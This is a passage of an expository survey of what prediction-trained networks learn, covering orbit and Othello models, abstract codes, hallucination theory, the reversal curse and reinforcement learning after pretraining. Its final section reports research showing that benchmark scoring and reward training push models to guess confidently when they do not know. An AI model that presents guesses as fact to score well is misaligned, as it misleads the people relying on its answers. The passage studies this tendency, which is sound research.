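In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed the training to favour a Newtonian solution. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the true coordinates from the learned codes with an R² of 0.86. In a one-dimensional test, Liu and colleagues found that the probe's error grew as V^1.33/D^1.15, where V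 is the number of bins and D the amount of data. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the error the same.

They removed this problem by using continuous coordinates, and added noise to the earlier positions during training so that small errors would not build up. With a long record of past positions, the network fitted ellipses as Kepler did. When they limited it to the most recent positions, it represented forces instead. The reason is that for small time steps Δt,

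r(t+Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a is the acceleration. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, so the network has to work out a from the current position. The training orbits all had the same gravitational constant and solar mass, which makes this task easier than the original one. It is still good evidence that the preference of the network, and not only the content of the data, determined which description it learned.

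### Which distinctions lower the loss

These results are consistent if one asks how much each piece of the hidden state improves prediction on the training data. Suppose a network treats two situations as one. They make up shares p₁ and p₂ of the training predictions, and their correct next-token probabilities are q₁ and q₂. The best the network can do is to predict the weighted average q̄ in both, which raises the average loss by

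p₁D(q₁‖q̄) + p₂D(q₂‖q̄)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The cost is zero if the two situations have the same next-token probabilities, though it may appear later if their futures differ. It is tiny if one of them is rare. If a kind of state makes up 0.1 percent of the predictions, as the late and distant taxi positions did, an extra bit of loss on each adds only 0.001 bits to the average.

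So a network at the lowest possible loss must preserve every distinction that affects the training sequences, but one very close to that loss can miss many. Lowering the loss also doesn't require a network to represent situations that never occur in its training data. Taxis on shortest routes are never forced off course, and the networks trained on these routes failed as soon as this happened. Random walks use all the streets in many different orders, so knowing the whole map helps to predict them. The random-walk set was also the largest, with 91 million sequences compared with 2.9 million for the shortest routes. But the set with altered street lengths had 31 million and gave no better results than the shortest routes, so size alone does not explain the difference.

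Othello shows a similar contrast. In the 2024 tests, the network trained on random games did well on both compression and distinction and handled detours almost perfectly. The one trained on championship games failed both tests and could not handle detours. This may be because experts play only a small part of the possible games, but the championship training set was also more than 100 times smaller.

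The 2025 experiments also suggest that networks may keep only as much information about the board as their predictions need. Vafa and colleagues gave each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained networks further on a few labelled examples. A network that relied on the board would give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same position. The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 out of a perfect 1 on this test, no better than the 0.708 of a transformer with no previous Othello training. Networks often treated different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network with the Mamba architecture to output the board itself, many of its wrong boards had exactly the right set of legal moves.

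This is consistent with the editing experiments. A network can use a representation of the board to choose its moves and also carry other information, such as which discs have just changed colour. When trained further on arbitrary labels, it may then rely on that other information instead of the board.

### Several tasks and parallel codes

A probe also reveals little about how a network arranges the information it contains. For example, a network that sorts handwritten digits into odd or even and into small or large could represent the four classes in two dimensions or in four.

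| Class | Code in two dimensions | Code in four dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Small, odd | (−1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Small, even | (−1, −1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Large, odd | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Large, even | (1, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

A linear probe trained on all four classes can read oddness perfectly from either code. If it is trained only on small digits, with its weights starting at zero, it learns the weights (0, 1) for the first code and (1, −1, 0, 0) for the second. The first set of weights also works for large digits, but the second gives zero for all of them.

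Neuroscientists call the first kind of code abstract. The step from even to odd has the same direction whether the digit is small or large. The parallelism score measures this as the average cosine of the angle between such steps, and it is 1 for the first code and 0 for the second. In *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2026) prove that certain networks must arrive at an abstract code if training minimises the loss completely. The loss for a network with one hidden layer is

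Σ‖y − W₂φ(W₁x + b)‖² + λ₁(‖W₁‖² + ‖b‖²) + λ₂‖W₂‖²

where φ is the nonlinear function and λ₁ and λ₂ are the strengths of weight decay. The network learns several yes-or-no labels at once, and these labels are exactly the hidden variables of interest. Every combination of labels must be equally common. The inputs can range from completely unrelated to one another to already arranged like the labels. Under these conditions, every global minimum for ReLU units has an abstract code, and Wang and colleagues extend the result to two broad families of nonlinear functions and to deeper networks.

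The reason is easiest to see in a linear network. If the inputs for the four classes are at right angles, weight decay selects the factors of the input–output table with the smallest total squared weight. Two labels give a table of rank two, so the hidden layer that minimises this total uses two directions, one for each label, as in the first code. For nonlinear units, the proof replaces the search over weights with a search over distributions of hidden-unit activity. That problem is convex, so any solution to its optimality conditions is a global minimum.

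The theorem assumes that training reaches a global minimum, which gradient descent may not do. It also requires a label for each hidden variable. The taxi and orbit networks had no such labels, since they trained only to predict the next turn or position. The theorem implies that a programmer who wanted a network to form an abstract representation of a planet's mass and distance would do better to train it on tasks that require it to predict each of them.

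### Disordered internals behind correct outputs

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that trained networks are usually less orderly inside than their outputs suggest. It hypothesises that stochastic gradient descent on a specific objective tends to produce fractured and entangled representations. A representation is fractured when information about one concept is scattered over separate, redundant pieces, and entangled when functions that should be independent affect each other.

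The four-dimensional code for digits is a simple example of fracture, because it represents oddness with one direction for small digits and another for large ones. The network's answers are all correct, but changing how it treats odd digits would mean making the same change twice. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the problem in causal terms, saying that two representations can agree on all the observed data and still respond differently to an intervention.

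The hypothesis fits the orbit network, whose force predictions followed a different formula for each sample, and the parallel, imperfect circuits that some networks use for modular addition. It describes what training tends to produce, while the theorem on abstract codes identifies conditions under which the best solution is orderly. Othello-GPT is a partial counterexample, because it was trained only to predict moves and still developed a linear code for the board. The taxi network trained on random walks shows the opposite of the problem the hypothesis describes, since its routes were incoherent even though its underlying map was mostly accurate.

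## Language models trained to predict text

Like the Othello and taxi networks, large language models are first trained to predict the next token from the ones before it. But nobody can write down the process that produces books, websites and program code, so researchers cannot compare a model's predictions with the correct probabilities, as they could for small artificial processes. They have to use the model's loss and mistakes to infer what it has learned.

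### Entropy, rules and isolated facts

A language model gives a text the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the log loss on the text is the sum of the losses on its tokens. As *EMO* (2023) sets out, training minimises the cross-entropy between the real distribution of text, p, and the model's distribution, q. By the earlier calculation for log loss, this equals

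H(p) + D(p‖q)

No model can have a loss below the entropy H(p), so training can reduce only the divergence D(p‖q). Researchers can measure the loss, which is the sum of the two, but not either term separately.

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and fitted a curve to their losses. The curve levels off at 1.69 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), which is an estimate of the text's entropy, and predicts a loss of about 1.94 for their largest model, Chinchilla. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data and estimated the entropy at 1.82. The difference between the two estimates is about half the gap between Chinchilla's predicted loss and the original estimate, so the loss alone is a poor guide to how much a model still has to learn.

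A model can reduce the divergence by learning different kinds of structure. Rules, such as the agreement of a verb with its subject, also apply to sentences the model has never seen. Stock phrases and the capitals of countries follow no general rule, but they come up so often that the model can learn each one separately. The birthday of a private person may appear only once, and no other text helps to predict it. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes the standard distinction between systematic facts, which follow from rules, and arbitrary facts, which a learner can get only by observing them.

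If learning verb agreement removes one bit of uncertainty at one token in 100, it lowers the average loss by 0.01 bits per token. Memorising a birthday that comes up once in ten billion tokens lowers the loss by log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, each time it appears, which averages less than a billionth of a bit per token. Memorising ten million such birthdays would lower the average loss almost as much as learning the rule, but the model would have to store every one of them.

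Rules and isolated facts also compete for a model's capacity. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides the information a model retains into rules, facts that do not follow from the rules, and remaining information about which examples were in the training set. In experiments on artificial relations, adding facts that follow from other facts did not always help a model tell true isolated facts from false ones. More complicated rules could also increase the capacity the model needed, though the competition was weaker in larger models.

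### Invented birthdays and the singleton rate

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that minimising prediction loss leads to hallucinations even if the training text contains no errors.

Suppose the training text states the birthdays of invented people, and each date is random. Of these statements, 80 percent concern people who come up repeatedly and 20 percent concern people who come up exactly once. This second figure is the singleton rate. It also estimates how often a new statement from the same source will concern a stranger, someone who never appeared in training. If a person accounts for a share s of all statements, the chance that they appear exactly once among N statements is Ns(1 − s)^(N−1). Adding this up over all people and dividing by N gives an expected singleton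 rate of

Σ s(1 − s)^(N−1)

The expected share of new statements about strangers is Σ s(1 − s)^N, which is almost the same sum. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose the model has memorised every birthday it saw. For a stranger, whose birthday it did not see, the best it can do is give all 365 dates the same probability, so a date it generates is wrong 364 times in 365. If strangers make up 20 percent of the questions, its overall error rate is about 19.9 percent. It could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but this would raise its loss if the training text always gives a date. Its loss on each stranger is 8.5 bits if it gives every date the same probability, and 15.2 bits if it gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest equally over the dates.

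Kalai and colleagues derive a more general result from a classification problem. A judge sees a question with an answer, which is valid half the time and a random wrong answer otherwise, and has to decide which it is. Any language model can serve as the judge by accepting the answers to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible wrong answers. The theorem is

generation error ≥ 2 × (judge's error) − |V|/|E| − δ

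where |V| is the number of valid answers. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the answers it accepts and the share of the training source's answers that are among them.

For birthdays, |E| is 364 and |V| is 2, because "I don't know" also counts as valid. The model in the example recognises the dates it has memorised. But it gives every date for a stranger a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the judge rejects the true date along with the false ones. It misjudges half the answers for strangers, or 10 percent of all answers. Since δ is zero here, the theorem guarantees a generation error of at least 19.45 percent, close to the actual 19.9 percent.

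The proof deals separately with the judge's two kinds of mistake. When the judge accepts a wrong answer, the model generates that answer at least twice as often as it appears in the test. When the judge rejects valid answers, calibration requires the model to give answers below the threshold as much total probability as the source gives them. Only a little of this probability can go to the few valid answers, so most of it goes to wrong ones.

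For a training set of N statements, the guaranteed minimum error rate is the singleton rate minus several corrections, one of which is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N. If the singleton rate is 20 percent, this minimum is about 7.7 percent for a million statements and 18 percent for 100 million.

### Errors that the singleton rate does not explain

The theorem applies only to models with a small δ. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that answers from a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" would never hallucinate, and they describe hallucination as inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond text prediction. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns found that hallucination depended on the singleton rate and on calibration, as the theory implies, but the size of each effect varied greatly between models and datasets. They also reduced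 hallucination by deliberately making a model overconfident about facts it had learned well. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier version of the bound needs an extra assumption about how evenly probability is spread over facts. Without it, the error term grows with the training set until the bound guarantees nothing.

Invented references to books and articles are harder to explain. Publications usually appear many times in training data, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have been notorious for making them up. Kalai and Vempala, who proved the earlier bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), acknowledge there that their analysis gives no statistical reason for such errors. The later work suggests that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles.

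Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, explain how limited storage could cause confident errors even about facts in the training data. They assume that the training text contains every true fact, that all other plausible claims are false, and that the facts are random and rare among plausible claims. A model that accepts every fact and a fraction ε of the false claims needs about log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. With 8 bits per fact, it accepts one false claim in 256. If there are a million false claims for every true one, it accepts about 3,900 false claims per fact.

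If the model forgets half the facts, this number falls to about four with the same 8 bits per fact. But log loss heavily penalises assigning a low probability to a true claim. Guo and Li prove that the best use of limited memory under log loss is to give all facts, and some false claims, the same high confidence. They observed this tendency in small transformers trained on random strings and in pretrained models fine-tuned on book identification numbers. The theorem describes optimal storage, which gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach.

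*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that a model began to predict attributes of people who were not in its training data, but with less confidence than for people who were. So the model's probabilities contain some information about whether a person appeared in the training data, although its answers may not reflect it.

### Facts learned in one direction

A model may also fail to use a fact it has stored. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 and other models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" (example from *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, 2024). The models learned to complete such sentences but almost never produced the name when a question began with the description. They gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. GPT-4 named a real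 celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but named the celebrity when given the parent only 33 percent of the time.

A simple language model shows why a gradient step on "A is B" need not help the model predict "B is A". In this model, each word w has an input vector u_w and an output vector v_w, and the score for B as the word after A is u_A·v_B. A gradient step on "A is B" moves u_A and v_B towards each other. The reverse prediction depends on the score u_B·v_A, but the step leaves u_B unchanged and moves v_A only slightly, as one of many wrong candidates for the next word. If each word had a single vector for both roles, the two scores would be equal and the model would learn both directions at once. Transformers have many layers between input and output, which generally removes this symmetry.

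If the description never comes before the name in text from the source, the population loss has no term for predicting the name from the description, even though the relation between the two is symmetric. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) likewise attributes part of the reversal curse to the training objective.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens because most facts are rare. They also trained models on reversed text that kept names in their normal word order, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks for the same amount of computation.

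Later models still showed the asymmetry. In tests published in 2025 by Nie and colleagues, GPT-4o was given a line from a famous Chinese poem and produced the next line 83 percent of the time, but the previous line only 34 percent. Their own model, LLaDA, which learns to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text, was worse than GPT-4o at next lines but did almost as well backwards as forwards. Berglund and colleagues had also found that models can easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so the failure lies in what training stores in the weights.

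### Answers that are probable as text

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues tested whether a language model's accuracy depends on how probable the correct answer is as ordinary text, even in tasks where that probability should be irrelevant. One task was to decode rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the sentences correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but 13 percent when it was an improbable one.

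A model that cannot decode perfectly has a reason to favour probable sentences. One of the improbable correct answers was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" Suppose the model's reading of the cipher favours "owl" over "own" by 100 to 1, but "own" is 1,000 times as likely in this position in ordinary text. Combining the two makes "own" ten times as likely as "owl". Choosing "own" is the best guess for ordinary sentences, but it is wrong here. The more reliably the model can decode the letters, the less the probability of the sentence should matter.

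Results for later models are consistent with this. In 2024, McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models on many of the tasks, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable. Letter counting has improved similarly. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, answered correctly by spelling out the word, which shows how intermediate steps can make a task easier.

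### Languages with unnatural rules

Noam Chomsky and others have claimed that language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones. Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training small GPT-2 models on altered English. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, at random or by a fixed permutation. Others reversed the words or moved the marker of a verb's number to exactly four words after the verb. The models generally learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions, and the random shuffles were the hardest to learn.

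Part of this follows from entropy alone. A sentence of ten different words has 10! possible orders, so shuffling it at random can add at most 21.8 bits of unpredictability. But a fixed, reversible permutation leaves the entropy of whole sentences unchanged. If a model has a higher loss on the permuted language than on the original, its divergence from the true distribution must also be higher, which reveals a bias in the architecture and training procedure.

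It is less clear whether this preference resembles a human one. Tim Hunter replied that the most important comparison was confounded by distance. The unnatural rule counts words, whereas human languages have rules about phrases. But the control language put the marker next to the verb, so distance alone could explain the difference. A better control would be a rule about phrases that puts the marker equally far from the verb.

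Later experiments gave mixed results. Yang and colleagues (2025) studied twelve languages and found that GPT-2 largely distinguished real languages from impossible ones. Ziv and colleagues (2025), who used a wider set of languages and alterations, found that in most cases GPT-2 learned the impossible version of a language as easily as the original. A bias towards languages in which nearby words predict one another fits the evidence better than a bias towards human grammar in particular.

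### Form and meaning

Even a model with the lowest possible loss might not understand the text it predicts. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on form (the observable marks or sounds of language) cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between form and communicative intent, which concerns something outside language. In their thought experiment, an intelligent octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other person asks for help making a weapon against a bear, it does not know what the words refer to.

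The argument depends on how much can be learned about the world from text. In 2021, Merrill and colleagues studied a precise version of this question, in which a learner can ask whether two expressions are equivalent in a given context. The learner can work out which expressions have the same meaning if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. For some languages in which values depend on context, as the value of a variable in a computer program does, no algorithm can do this.

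A second result, from 2022, is more favourable to learning from text. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen considered speakers who try to be informative and avoid saying what is redundant. If sentence x entails sentence y, saying y after x adds as little as saying y twice. For an ideal model of such speakers' text, x entails y exactly when

P(xy) / P(x, end) = P(yy) / P(y, end)

where "end" means that the speaker stops. The probabilities of texts therefore reveal which sentences follow from which. Real writers are less economical. When Merrill and colleagues tested the idea on natural text in 2024, they could detect entailment better than chance, but with the test reversed, perhaps because people often repeat and explain what they have already implied. Entailment is also a relation between sentences, so recovering it doesn't establish what any sentence refers to.

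Some philosophers argue that a model trained on text could still refer to things in the world. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a person can refer to Shakespeare without having met him, because earlier speakers' use of the name connects it to him, and that a model's words might refer in the same way. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, discuss what a model's internal states represent. On the theory they use, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and a process of selection has given it the function of doing so. They argue that training on human preferences can meet this condition, because people judge answers partly by whether they are true of the world, and that text prediction alone might meet it in some cases.

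Experiments can test part of this. The editing experiments on Othello-GPT showed that the network uses its internal encoding of the board, and tracking the board lowered its loss. This comes close to what Coelho Mollo and Millière require for meaning, but calling it meaning depends on accepting their theory. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation to a speaker's intent, and measuring prediction loss cannot show whether that relation exists.

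### The associationist reading

In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) connects deep learning to an older theory that people and animals learn by gradually adjusting associations in response to experience. He argues that the central method of modern AI is supervised learning, in which a system improves by comparing its outputs with correct ones. Text prediction fits this description because the text supplies the correct next token. In his view, the main achievement was to recast very different problems so that the same gradual, error-driven method could solve them.

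The Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning is exactly gradient descent on squared error for a single linear unit. It changes the strength of each cue in proportion to the difference between the actual outcome and the prediction from all the cues together. This explains blocking, in which an animal that has learned to expect food after a tone learns little about a light added later, because there is almost no error left to correct. The same lack of remaining error causes gradient starvation in image classifiers.

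Rothschild qualifies his conclusion. The trained system need not itself work by association, so a model can reason through a problem even if it learned to do so by gradual correction. Success also depends on architectures far more elaborate than the associationists imagined, and a common learning mechanism is compatible with innate biases for particular domains. These qualifications matter because the same error-driven rule produced different solutions when researchers changed the architecture, the starting weights or the encoding of the data. Rothschild observes that deep networks do not recover Newton's laws from the motion of physical systems, but Liu and colleagues came closer by changing how their network received the positions of the planets.

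### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Most language models that the public uses have had further training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a reward scores them, for instance by whether a mathematical result is correct or how well people would like the answer. A common objective is to maximise

E[r(y)] − β D(π‖π₀)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this stage, and β sets the strength of the pull towards π₀. The average is over the model's own answers. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y)e^(r(y)/β), which need not match the distribution of any text.

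Suppose the pretrained model, when asked about a stranger's birthday, guesses a date 99 percent of the time and otherwise answers "I don't know". Suppose also that it has to treat all strangers and dates alike, and that β is 0.1. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess earns 1/365 of a point on average, and the odds of guessing rise from 99:1 to about 102:1. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, a guess loses 0.995 points on average, and the odds fall to about 1:210. The pretrained model's prediction loss is the same in both cases.

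Most tests favour guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined marked every answer as either right or wrong, so "I don't know" earned no points. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, then tested four recent models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each question twice and gives no answer if the two responses disagree. The shares of wrong answers in the table are calculated from the published scores.

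| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed many errors but lowered the accuracy of every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the safeguard improved scores under every penalty they tried. This shows how a scoring rule can make guessing look better, but not that benchmarks caused these models to guess.

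Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between prediction loss and calibration on which the birthday argument depends. Kalai and colleagues reprint measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the probabilities it assigned to its answers matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning but less closely afterwards. A low prediction loss is evidence that a pretrained model is close, on average, to the distribution of its training text, but it is not enough to predict whether the finished model will guess, abstain or work through a problem.

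Pretraining still affects what reinforcement learning can achieve, because the model can earn a reward only for an answer it sometimes produces. Researchers disagree about how strict this limit is. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning models beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models solved more problems when both had many attempts. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes the model more likely to use solutions it could already produce. *ProRL*, a paper from Nvidia researchers that year, reports that longer training let the model solve some tasks that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had.
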